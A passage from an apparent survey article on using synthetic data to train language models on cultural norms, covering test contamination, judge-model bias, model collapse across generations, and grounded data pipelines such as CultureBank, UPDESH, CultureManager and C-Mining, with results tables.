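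In a further experiment, Olmo 3 was trained on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, although the training data didn't include the other half in any form. Accuracy did not rise on a separate set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those and might not have shown an improvement anyway. Training on ordinary text about similar topics had almost no effect on MuSR accuracy.

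Spiesberger and colleagues didn't study cultural tests, but the same thing could easily happen with them. A model can learn how a particular test presents its problems and what kind of answer scores well. Deleting every duplicate from the training data wouldn't remove this advantage if the remaining examples came from the same procedure as the test. NORMCRAFT's larger gain on its own held-out examples fits this explanation.

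### Do judges favour their own students?

A judge may also prefer a trained model whose writing resembles its own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

To measure the bias for a pair of students, the researchers took each student's win rate W_own from the judge that had written its training data, and the average W_avg of its win rates from both judges. The score is the mean over both students of

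(W_own − W_avg) / W_avg.

If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%. The student's score is 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than 50%.

The score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini students built on Mistral-7B. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the generators, and to 2.8% when they came from another series in the same family. For the GPT-4o and Llama students, it was close to zero even with the original judges. Because the score only detects differences between judges, this may mean that there was no bias or that the two judges had similar preferences.

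Style seems to be an important cause of the bias. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three kinds of student apart 82% of the time. In a later version of the experiment, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The bias was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger for subjective ones. Many questions about manners and values are subjective, so cultural tests are probably vulnerable to it.

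CultureLLM reduced this risk by using Gemini Pro as the judge. Changing the judge helps less with shared stereotypes, which Gemini and GPT-4 may both have learned from similar web pages.

Writing the test can add a bias of its own. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate them into English and judge the translations. Each model ranked itself first on the test it had written and judged. Some advantage remained when an unrelated scoring program replaced the judge. The researchers trace this to the repetitive text that models produce in languages they write poorly, which is easier for the same model to translate. However, *Silencer* (2025) found that some models tended to score too low on model-written tests.

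### Can judges recognise cultural mistakes?

Judge models can miss errors even when they have no link to the trained model. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked mistakes in 1,050 long replies from language models. One story set in Indonesia used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of only 0.51 for locating the mistakes, and no judge found more than 48% of the mistakes the speakers had marked. The judges were especially weak on connotation and missing context, which are also hard for a generator to get right.

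The reliability of judge models also varies between cultures. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities rated AI-generated stories about their communities. The scores from all five judge models correlated strongly with the Luo ratings (0.82 to 0.89), but none correlated reliably with the AmaXhosa ratings. The judges gave the Xichangana stories between 60 and 69 points, while community members gave them an average of 24.5. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports a similar problem within one culture. Its judge agreed closely with a human annotator on one criterion, but on two others it gave average scores of 0.57 and 0.51, while the annotator's average was 0.05.

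Judges seem to do better when they can check a reply against a written norm. Two judges in *The Culture Within* (2026) agreed with the majority of three annotators on 90% of 20 such replies, and most of their mistakes were too strict. *CURE* (2025) also found correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 between its judge and trained annotators on 400 replies. So a judge can be useful, but good agreement in one culture or on one task doesn't carry over to the next. *Jury Duty* (2026) warns that developers also train models on judges' scores, which can pass a judge's cultural bias on to the next model.

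### How much does the wording matter?

Survey tests don't use judges, but their scores can depend on the format of the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew surveys. They varied the format without changing the meaning, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number.

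Khan and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that the shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114. On a four-point question, one step is a third of the scale, so the typical difference between countries is only about a third of a step. A small bias, such as favouring the first option, can easily exceed that difference.

CultureLLM's training gives the model practice with a survey's format, and that practice alone could raise its survey score. Khan and colleagues tested general models, so their study doesn't show how large this effect is after cultural training.

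They also tested whether results on some of Hofstede's dimensions predict results on the others. They grouped 65 countries by one or a few dimensions and compared these groups with groups based on all six. With few dimensions, the match was close to chance for both human and model answers. A model that fits a country on power distance may therefore fit it badly on individualism.

Even the set of answer options can create a finding. Earlier work had concluded that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between countries. They recommend that researchers commit to their methods in advance, as many social scientists do, and try to disprove their own results.

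### What an independent test needs

The facts in a test should come from people in the culture, and not from any survey or norm collection used to make the training data. Local people should also choose the topics. For example, someone in Amman who lists what foreign guests get wrong may name a mistake that no model has written about.

Where possible, developers should score models against recorded human answers and ask each question in several formats. Local readers should judge open-ended replies. If that is too expensive, developers should use a judge model from a different family than the models that generated the data and wrote the questions, and compare its judgments with those of local readers in every culture the test covers.

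Even a fully independent test still needs two controls: the untrained model with a good prompt, and a version trained on another country's data.

The test also has to be large enough. With 50 situations, the human comparison between NORMCRAFT and few-shot prompting had a margin of about 12 points either way. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing this one to 2.7 points, NORMCRAFT's lead under the GPT judge, would take about

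50 × (12 / 2.7)² ≈ 1,000 situations,

roughly twice as many as SafeWorld's cultural questions provide.

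## What happens when synthetic text is used to train later models?

A model trained on synthetic cultural data produces text, some of which may end up in the training data of later models, either because a developer reuses it or because people post it on websites that developers copy. Errors and omissions in that text then carry over into the next round of training.

### How a custom disappears

Suppose 2% of the people in a country keep a certain wedding custom. A developer collects descriptions of 100 weddings and trains a model on them. The chance that none of them mentions the custom is

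(1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 0.13.

Now suppose the model reproduces its training data perfectly and writes 100 new descriptions to train the next model, and each later model does the same. The custom may appear four times in one sample and once in the next, and any sample could miss it entirely. After ten samples, there is about a 70% chance that it has disappeared. Once it has, later models can't recover it without new data.

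With a larger sample of 1,000 descriptions per round, the chance of losing the custom within ten rounds falls to about 3%. But a custom that one person in 1,000 keeps would still have a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, used the term "model collapse" for the decline of models trained on earlier models' output. Models lose rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. They proved that if each model learns only from a fixed-size sample of its predecessor's output, the chain eventually produces a single outcome, even when every model copies its sample perfectly. Real models also make learning errors, which can speed up the decline.

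To test the effect of training on synthetic text, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and then on text from its own earlier versions. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first version continued with a muddled account of church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance declined only slightly when each round included 10% of the original data.

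CultureLLM and CulturePark keep one survey answer per culture, so a view that 2% of people hold is lost before the first round of training.

### Keeping the original data

In these experiments, new synthetic text replaced all or most of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that data on the internet accumulates instead. They trained chains of small language models on children's stories. The models got worse at predicting the original stories with every round when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to the old ones.

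A simplified mathematical model helps explain the difference. If each round of replacement adds an error c, the total after n rounds is n × c. With accumulation, the new text is a shrinking part of the whole, and round i adds at most c/i². However many rounds follow, the total can't exceed

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = c × π²/6 ≈ 1.64c.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment, so it shows the benefit of keeping the starting text, whether or not people wrote it. In a similar test with photographs of faces, models trained on accumulated data still generated both men and women after several rounds, but they no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. Rare customs could be lost in the same way, since they are more like these details than like the main features of a face.

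### Where the debate stands in 2026

Recent accounts still differ in emphasis. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and possible even when the synthetic share is small. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that enough human data can prevent collapse, but that small, fixed proportions of it are insufficient.

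Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from researchers defining the term differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, some about a model's average error and others about the loss of rare data. They expect no catastrophic rise in average error as long as developers keep real data. They do expect rare data to disappear, but nobody yet knows how fast.

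Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured both effects in the same chain of models. Le trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained 12 more generations on different mixtures of human and synthetic text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Training data in each round | Rare words remaining in the data | Perplexity on human text, compared with the start |
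|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All past data kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

With 10% fresh text, the decline stops, but only after half the rare words have disappeared. Keeping all past data scores 100% almost by definition, because the original words are still in the collection, but the model might not use them.

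Le also repeated the OPT-125m experiment. After ten rounds of training on purely synthetic text, 59% of the rare words remained, whereas sampling losses alone would have left 33%. Le suggests this is probably because every generation started from the same pretrained model, which could supply some of the missing words again. Cultural facts could return in the same way, but only if the model had learned them in pretraining, which may miss local customs.

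Filtering can make the losses worse. When Le kept only synthetic text that looked likely when judged against separate human writing, 2% of the rare words remained, compared with 20% for a random half. Filters for cultural data often favour typical answers too. CAReDiO rewards answers that its simulated raters rate as representative of a culture, which could exclude unusual but genuine views.

Even perfect copying can't keep up with a changing world. In Le's model, the share of facts that a chain of models gets right settles at

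q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u)),

where φ is the share of facts that fresh data supplies in each round, σ is the chance that copying preserves a fact, and u is the share of facts that change. Suppose fresh data supplies 20% of the facts, copying is perfect and 5% of the facts change per round. The models will then be right about 83% of the facts and give outdated answers about the other 17%. Keeping old survey answers may therefore protect a rare custom, but it won't reveal that people have since changed their minds.

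The outcome also depends on the kind of human text used. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, trained chains of 20 generations of models on Twitter posts, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Human and synthetic texts accumulated in a pool, but each new model trained on a sample of only 4,000 texts. On one set of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when one in 16 new posts was synthetic. They fell more at one in eight and one in four, and the losses levelled off when about half the new posts were synthetic. Quality and variety fell less on other datasets.

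Kovač and colleagues also tracked the political lean of the generated posts. The initial bias grew, shrank or reversed, depending on the human posts. Repeated training may therefore not always strengthen a stereotype.

### What passes from one model to the next

The study by Shimabucoro and colleagues covers only one round of training, but it shows in the most detail what a model picks up from its generator. They tested six pairings of generator and trained model, using more than 26 measures of social bias, toxicity, writing style and the accuracy of a model's confidence. Llama 2 13B's score for bias about disability, for example, rose from 7.7% to 13.9% after training on answers from the smaller Llama 2 7B. Some models' replies more than doubled in length after training.

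Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six pairings, and by 40% in the worst case. The models did not necessarily inherit this from the model that wrote their training data, since fine-tuning can also make a model forget its earlier safety training. Models trained on their own answers changed less than those trained on another model's.

Training on synthetic text also passed on preferences. When Llama 2 7B acted as a judge, it chose answers from Mixtral's family slightly more often after training on Mixtral's text (54.9% of the time, up from 52.6%).

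Developers can also use inheritance deliberately. Shimabucoro and colleagues collected several answers to each prompt and trained on the least toxic one, which cut Llama 2 7B's score for worst-case toxicity from 71.7 to 42.7. This works because software can score toxicity fairly easily, but judging whether a statement about Jordanian families is true is much harder.

Some traits may pass from one model to another through text that doesn't mention them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats. Researchers have found this effect in several GPT, Qwen and Gemma models, although the paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters.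 The experiments it describes don't test whether cultural attitudes can pass between models in this way. If they can, checking each sentence for stereotypes won't catch them.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), a study of gender and work, comes closest to measuring a cultural stereotype over several rounds of training. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 occupations, then on five rounds of biographies it had written itself. They tested how well each version recognised the occupations of men and women in real biographies. To calculate a gap score, they squared the difference between the success rates for men and women in each occupation, then averaged the squares across occupations.

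The gap score was 13.2 after training on the human biographies. When the model completed biographies from their opening words, the score reached 19.4 by the fifth round. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's general knowledge score had dropped to the level of guessing, and it recognised occupations less often, so the smaller gap does not show that its judgments had become fairer.

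Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other signs of collapse appear. The first round fits this, because the gap widened while general knowledge barely changed. But on a separate test where models choose between stereotyped and other sentences, the preference for stereotypes was slightly lower after five rounds of completed biographies than before.

### Ten generations of language

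In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how grammar and word use changed over ten generations. "Cultural evolution" in the title refers to a theory about how languages change as people learn them from one another, and the experiment doesn't involve cultural norms.

The researchers used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In each round, a model continued 50,000 short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the results. Changes could therefore carry over from one round to the next only through the generated text.

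Rare constructions lost the most variety. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of English sentence patterns had kept 32% of its original variety, measured as entropy, while the most common quarter had kept 88%. Patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures. Irregular verb forms in English became 43% less common, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation. German and Turkish word forms also became more regular.

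Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For Llama 2, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they started from artificial text with completely regular grammar, the score began at 0.52 and ended at 0.33, close to the 0.31 in the first case. This agrees with a theory that a chain of learners drifts towards what the learners were initially disposed to believe. If the same happened with cultural data, the model's original assumptions about Jordan would gradually replace accurate answers.

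A filter slowed the decline. A larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent and whether it survived summarising. Keeping the best 70% left the consistency score at 0.48 after ten generations, compared with 0.33 for a random 70%. Unlike Le's filter for likely text, this one selected passages that communicated something. But it could still keep false statements about a culture, because these can be clear, consistent and easy to summarise.

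No published study appears to have trained several generations of models on norm data for particular cultures. Predictions about the effect of repeated training on such data are therefore extrapolations from results on words, grammar, social media posts and gender.

### Will AI text make cultures more alike?

Forecasts about the effects of synthetic text often combine two processes. *Technohybridism* (2026) separates a closed loop, in which models train on model-written text, from an open one, in which people and institutions choose which machine-written phrases to keep using. Most of the experiments above concern the closed loop.

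Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, predict that model collapse will affect communities with little data or money first. If people write 9 million web pages in one country and 1 million in another, and AI adds 1 million pages in each, the synthetic share is 10% in the first and 50% in the second. Communities with few human-written texts also find it harder to pay for more.

This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In a preliminary demonstration with GPT-2, a model from 2019, Jarvis and colleagues found that adding generated sentences made the model distinguish less sharply between several languages. The largest changes were in Swedish and Polish, which are not among the languages with the least text. They also acknowledge that models might stabilise if enough real data remains, and that asking a model for a particular language may protect that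 language from disappearing. Methods such as CulturePark similarly ask for each culture by name, though this doesn't protect minority views within the culture.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that writing style has already become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers as people use language models more. The paper forecasts that people will absorb the models' habits of expression and reasoning, and that later models will learn these habits from people's writing. The fall in stylistic variety has been measured, but it doesn't show that people's values or customs have become more alike.

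Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, considers how this could affect Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. Poor AI support might push speakers towards a dominant language, while fluent but standardised AI text might displace local vocabulary and forms of politeness. Chang leaves open whether a model's loss of variety affects how a community uses its language. AI could also help people produce more in Hakka without much loss of variety, especially if speakers correct the output and keep writing for themselves.

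## Does basing the generation on outside text remove the circularity?

A developer can give the generator outside text to turn into training examples, so that it doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. Researchers call this grounding. For Jordan, the text might be a Wikipedia article on weddings, a few web pages, or comments from people who have lived in Amman. Grounding is the most direct remedy for data circularity because facts can come from outside the generator.

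The data processing inequality limits a generator G's unaided text to what G already holds about a culture C. If the generator also reads documents D, the limit on its text T rises to

I(C; T) ≤ I(C; G) + I(C; D | G),

where the last term is what the documents reveal about the culture beyond what the generator already holds. That term may be small for Wikipedia, which most generators have probably seen in pretraining. The formula also gives only an upper limit. A generator can ignore the documents and write from memory, and the result may look just as well sourced.

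In grounded methods, the developer generally finds text, selects passages about the culture, has a model rewrite them as examples, and filters the results. Five systems show how much a model can still decide in these steps. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses social media comments. *CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from Wikipedia pages retrieved for a planned list of topics, though the paper suggests that part of the data could also be used for fine-tuning. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) provides training data for 13 Indian languages. CultureManager, the method in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, searches the web for material suited to a particular task. C-Mining, from Zeng and colleagues, looks for seeds in Wikipedia without asking a language model what is cultural.

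| System | Outside text | What finds or selects it | What writes the examples | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureBank | English TikTok and Reddit comments | Hashtags, keywords and a small classifier | Llama 2 and Mixtral | Whether 200 descriptions were traceable and meaningful |
| CultureSynth | Wikipedia, in English and the target language | GPT-4's keywords and a model's judgment of each page | A language model | Clarity, relevance and answer quality |
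| UPDESH | Wikipedia in each language | For cultural items, Wikipedia's own categories | Qwen3-235B | 2,000 examples in five languages |
| CultureManager | Google results | GPT-4o's search queries and summaries | GPT-4o | No individual examples |
| C-Mining | Wikipedia in six languages | Distances between embeddings | Qwen3-235B | Whether the seeds were culturally specific |

### Finding the text

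In CultureManager, GPT-4o writes the search queries from the name of a culture, a task and some sample inputs, so its choices limit what the search can return. One query was about how German cultural values influence workplaces. From the results, GPT-4o produced a training example stating that Germans strictly follow rules and regulations at work. A web page may well say so, but GPT-4o had searched for a generalisation about Germans and could have given the same answer without searching. All the queries are in English, which probably favours pages written for foreign readers, although some of the retrieved pages and finished examples are in other languages.

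CultureSynth tries to avoid such gaps by starting from five library classification systems, which it merges into 12 main topics and 130 subtopics. These systems have their own biases. For example, law has separate entries for Canada, Germany and the United States, but only one for Africa and one for Asia and Eurasia. CultureSynth then prompts GPT-4 to answer as an expert on each country, "from a local's perspective", whether a subtopic differs there from the rest of the world, and to list narrower topics and keywords. If GPT-4 doesn't identify a subject as distinctive in Korea, CultureSynth doesn't look it up.

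Chitale and colleagues left more of this choice to Wikipedia's editors. They went two or three levels down through the site's categories for the culture of India and of its states and territories, and sampled 26,800 items on subjects such as festivals, food and architecture. The dataset covers 14 languages, including English, and has about 14 times as many cultural examples as items, so each item seems to appear once in every language. The Assamese examples are therefore probably no more about Assam than the Tamil ones are.

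This cultural material makes up only about 4% of UPDESH's 9.5 million examples. Roughly three-quarters of the dataset consists of English reasoning exercises that Llama-3.1-405B translated, on the assumption that mathematics and logic depend little on culture.

### Choosing what counts as cultural

For CultureSynth, a model classifies each retrieved page as describing differences between countries, knowledge specific to one country, or neither. The program drops pages in the last group. This makes sense for a test of cultural differences, but training data filtered this way would leave out much of ordinary life. A page about Jordanians wanting to make their parents proud might be dropped, because people in many other countries want the same thing.

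People also disagree about where to draw this line. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) had three annotators per language label samples of training data by kind of cultural content, or as having none. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the annotators' agreement ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean. A language model's agreement with the majority label ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. The model was not clearly less reliable than a person, but when one model sorts millions of texts, its way of classifying culture shapes the whole dataset.

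Sahu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small multilingual model on the 15% of a general dataset that the sorting model labelled as cultural. Accuracy on NormAd, the test of social norms, rose by only 0.2 points. It fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in different cultures, and by 5 points on mathematics. The dataset consisted largely of prompts translated from English, so there may have been little cultural knowledge to select.

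A base model trained on the full dataset with the labels attached scored 8 points higher on NormAd than the same model trained without labels, but a point lower on BLEnD. The labels apparently helped the model apply the norms it had learned but did not add everyday knowledge.

### Turning passages into examples

Even with the right page, the generator may add material from memory. CultureSynth prompts the model for up to three points on which a country differs from others. If the page mentions no other country, the model is instructed to explain how the United States differs, based on its own knowledge. The resulting example combines a fact from Wikipedia with a contrast from pretraining, and uses the United States as the standard of comparison.

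In CultureManager, GPT-4o generates more of the content itself. For a task such as detecting hate speech, it uses a summary of the search results to write realistic posts, half of them hateful and half not. The subject comes from the web, but GPT-4o supplies both the post and the label, and the label is the cultural judgment that the trained model is supposed to learn. If GPT-4o's labels are wrong about what people in Turkey find offensive, an accurate web page about Turkey won't necessarily correct them.

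In a version of NORMCRAFT, Zhang and colleagues add three retrieved statements to the norm-writing model's prompt. They warn the model that the statements may be irrelevant or describe another country, and tell it to use only those that apply. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the choice of outside facts to the model.

CultureBank ties its output more closely to what people wrote. Shi and colleagues collected 720,000 English TikTok comments with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock", posted between 2019 and 2023. They processed these in four steps:

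1. A small classifier, trained on 280 labelled comments, picked out those about culture. It was right for 79% of a test sample.
2. Llama-2-70B extracted details such as the group, the setting and the behaviour, with 82% accuracy.
3. A program grouped similar descriptions and discarded groups with fewer than five.
4. A version of Mixtral, trained on 1,000 summaries by GPT-4, wrote one description for each remaining group.

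After a check for offensive content and personal information, this left 11,754 descriptions. A similar process for Reddit produced another 11,236.

The minimum of five excludes one person's odd experience or a model's isolated mistake, but it also excludes customs that few people mention. Each description has an agreement level, the share of its comments that support it. This preserves some of the disagreement that CultureLLM removes by averaging. However, people who comment on culture shock are not a representative sample of any country.

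Summaries can also misstate whom a comment is about. One CultureBank entry reports that some people in South Africa are frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes separately. South African shops normally display prices with tax included, so the complaint may have come from South Africans abroad.

### Checking the results

People who check grounded data often test whether an example matches a source, which is easier than finding out whether it is true. Shi and colleagues had four annotators look for online support for a sample of CultureBank's descriptions, and the annotators found it for about 94% of them. The researchers chose this standard because personal experiences are hard to fact-check, but a widespread stereotype would easily meet it too.

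For CultureSynth, two native speakers per language checked 120 question-and-answer pairs and compared the answers with Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues report that 98.8% of the answers were high quality. The annotators considered 84% of the questions culturally relevant overall, but only 67% of the Korean ones and 71% of the Arabic ones. The retrieval apparently produced accurate answers more reliably than it found culturally relevant subjects.

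UPDESH's automatic filters removed text in the wrong language and text with too much repetition, but they can't detect false statements. Chitale and colleagues had native speakers and GPT-4o rate 2,000 examples in Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o's ratings matched the native speakers' in 96–98% of cases on toxicity, but in only 45–60% on fluency and on whether a character in a dialogue stayed consistent.

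The high agreement figure is weak evidence of GPT-4o's skill. The examples came from harmless topics, and in one set of 500, people flagged only one as problematic, so a judge that approved everything in that set would have agreed with them 99.8% of the time. The low figures are more informative. The native speakers gave nearly everything the top score, so GPT-4o was presumably stricter in most of the disagreements, and a developer who used it as a filter might throw away good Assamese text.

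CultureManager relied on automation throughout. The paper says GPT-4o's alignment guarantees that the retrieved content is trustworthy, but training a model to behave well doesn't make its summaries accurate. The researchers didn't have people check individual examples because that would have made the method slower and harder to scale.

The researchers checked the synthetic data for test questions by converting each text into a hash, a short code calculated from its exact characters, and found no matches with the test sets. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, so this check would miss any reworded question. The method used 10% of each task's inputs as examples of style. According to the paper, the test data stayed out of the generation process, but the synthetic examples still imitate the form of the test.

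### How CultureManager compares with CultureLLM

CultureManager uses LoRA to train a separate set of added parameters, called an adapter, for each culture. The model first classifies each incoming text by culture, then uses the matching adapter. This is meant to stop one culture's answers from interfering with another's.

*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* compares this system's data with CultureLLM's, using about 1,000 examples per culture from each. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five training runs. The first five rows cover moderation tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, two per culture. The others cover the hard version of CulturalBench with Qwen2.5-7B. "Prompt" means the untrained model received a detailed role-play prompt.

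| Test | Untrained | Prompt | CultureLLM, one culture | CultureLLM, all cultures | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic moderation | 31.0 | 56.3 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Bengali moderation | 48.2 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese moderation | 30.0 | 27.6 | 31.8 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Spanish moderation | 48.4 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| Turkish moderation | 44.1 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 61.7 |
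| CulturalBench, China | 36.1 | 25.0 | 47.6 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| CulturalBench, Germany | 30.3 | 20.0 | 59.2 | 52.4 | 62.9 |
| CulturalBench, South Korea | 38.3 | 40.0 | 47.7 | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| CulturalBench, Spain | 58.3 | 45.0 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| CulturalBench, Turkey | 47.8 | 27.8 | 45.8 | 49.3 | 56.6 |

CultureManager beat the single-culture version of CultureLLM in every row of results, by about seven points on average for each kind of test. The outside text may not be the reason, because CultureManager's examples also have the same format as the test questions, while CultureLLM's are survey questions. The study has no version in which GPT-4o wrote the same kinds of examples without searching the web, so we can't tell whether the outside text helped.

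The German result shows how much format can matter. CultureLLM's data contains 50 survey answers and no facts about German food or etiquette, yet it nearly doubled the score on German questions. The test has 128 true-or-false statements, of which 35 are true. If F1 here measures success at finding the true ones, a model that always answered "true" would score about 43, compared with the untrained model's 30. Some of the gains may therefore come from a greater readiness to answer "true".

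The need for separate adapters is also less certain than the paper suggests, because combining all the cultures' data slightly raised CultureLLM's average on both kinds of test. CultureManager's own data did cause more interference when the researchers trained a single model on all of it, and they attribute this to the variety of task formats.

### Evidence from CultureBank and UPDESH

CultureBank's training results are mixed. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral on it and compared the model's answers with those in international opinion surveys, which are independent of TikTok. The similarity score rose from 79.5 to 81.8. Another version, trained to prefer better answers over worse ones, reached only 80.5. That version also scored lower than the original Mixtral on a test of American and Indian interpretations of everyday situations, by 3.6 points on the American labels and 5.4 on the Indian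 ones. CulturePark scored higher than CultureBank in its developers' comparison, but that comparison used tests of offensive language.

Chitale and colleagues trained Phi-4, a Microsoft model, on each of UPDESH's two parts separately. With the Wikipedia-based part alone, it scored 32.0 on language generation, almost as high as with the full dataset (32.7). With only the translated reasoning exercises, it scored 1.8, far below its score of 28.6 before this training. But the generation tests consist of translation and summarising, and only the Wikipedia-based part includes practice in both, so these scores are weak evidence about cultural knowledge.

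A comparison on everyday questions from Indian communities is more relevant. GPT-4o judged pairs of answers, and the model trained on the Wikipedia-based part won 52% of its comparisons, against 46% for the one trained on translated exercises. But the first model received the lower Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that depends on the strength of the opponents and the order of the games. GPT-4o's judgments of fluency had also often differed from those of native speakers.

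### C-Mining and the "self-reinforcing loop"

Zeng and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on language models both to choose seeds and to expand them. They argue that models choose well-known symbols and miss local detail. They also warn of a "self-reinforcing loop", in which a model that expands valid seeds drifts back to Western perspectives. To support this, they cite a study of whether models write naturally in languages other than English, a related problem, but that study doesn't examine what happens to cultural seeds.

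C-Mining replaces the model's choice of seeds with a geometric test. A multilingual encoder, a model that turns text in many languages into embeddings, tends to place the words for "apple" in different languages close together. A concept such as the Chinese *jianghu*, a social and moral order associated with ancient China, has no close counterpart and should stand apart. The method looks for such concepts as follows:

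1. It takes three million English Wikipedia articles and one million each in Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Spanish, and removes entries such as dates and measurements.
2. Within each language, it groups the articles by subject. It keeps those whose embeddings lie close to their neighbours' and whose paragraphs are related to one another.
3. It pools the remaining articles from all six languages and groups them again.
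4. It keeps a group only if it has at least five entries and more than 80% of them are in one language.

A group with 17 Chinese entries out of 20 (85%) would pass, but one with 15 (75%) would not. This search costs about $11 for a million entries, compared with an estimated $1,750 to have a language model do it.

No language model decides what is cultural here, but a group dominated by one language isn't necessarily about culture. Japanese editors might write thousands of articles about railway stations that nobody covers in Spanish. A custom that China and Japan share could end up in a mixed group and disappear. The method also distinguishes languages rather than countries, so it can't tell Mexico from Spain, and it doesn't search the Arabic Wikipedia.

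The check on paragraphs has a less obvious bias towards long articles, which tend to cover well-documented subjects. It calculates how evenly each paragraph's similarity is spread over the whole article, measured as entropy, and favours high values. With n paragraphs, the entropy can't exceed log n, so the maximum is about 3.0 for an article with 20 paragraphs and 1.4 for one with four. The published formula doesn't correct for article length.

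Qwen3-235B then writes 50,000 training examples from the selected groups. The prompts require it to stay within the source text, but they also require exceptions, regional contrasts, tempting wrong answers and a list of all the countries that share the custom. An article's title and opening paragraph would rarely contain all of this. C-Mining therefore also has a language model expand its seeds, which exposes it to some of the same risk.

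The table shows accuracy for two models trained on different data. "Stage one only" skips the comparison between languages.

| Model and training data | CulturalBench, hard | CultureScope | SAGE | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 34.8 | 80.6 | 93.2 | 77.1 |
| with CultureLLM | 39.0 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 74.8 |
| with CultureSPA | 30.2 | 82.2 | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| with CultureBank | 40.1 | 82.6 | 96.2 | 77.8 |
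| with C-Mining | 40.8 | 82.7 | 96.6 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 44.6 | 82.1 | 95.0 | 82.6 |
| with random Wikipedia seeds | 43.3 | 83.2 | 96.8 | 81.1 |
| with stage one only | 44.8 | 83.4 | 95.2 | 83.4 |
| with C-Mining | 47.0 | 84.4 | 97.6 | 85.8 |

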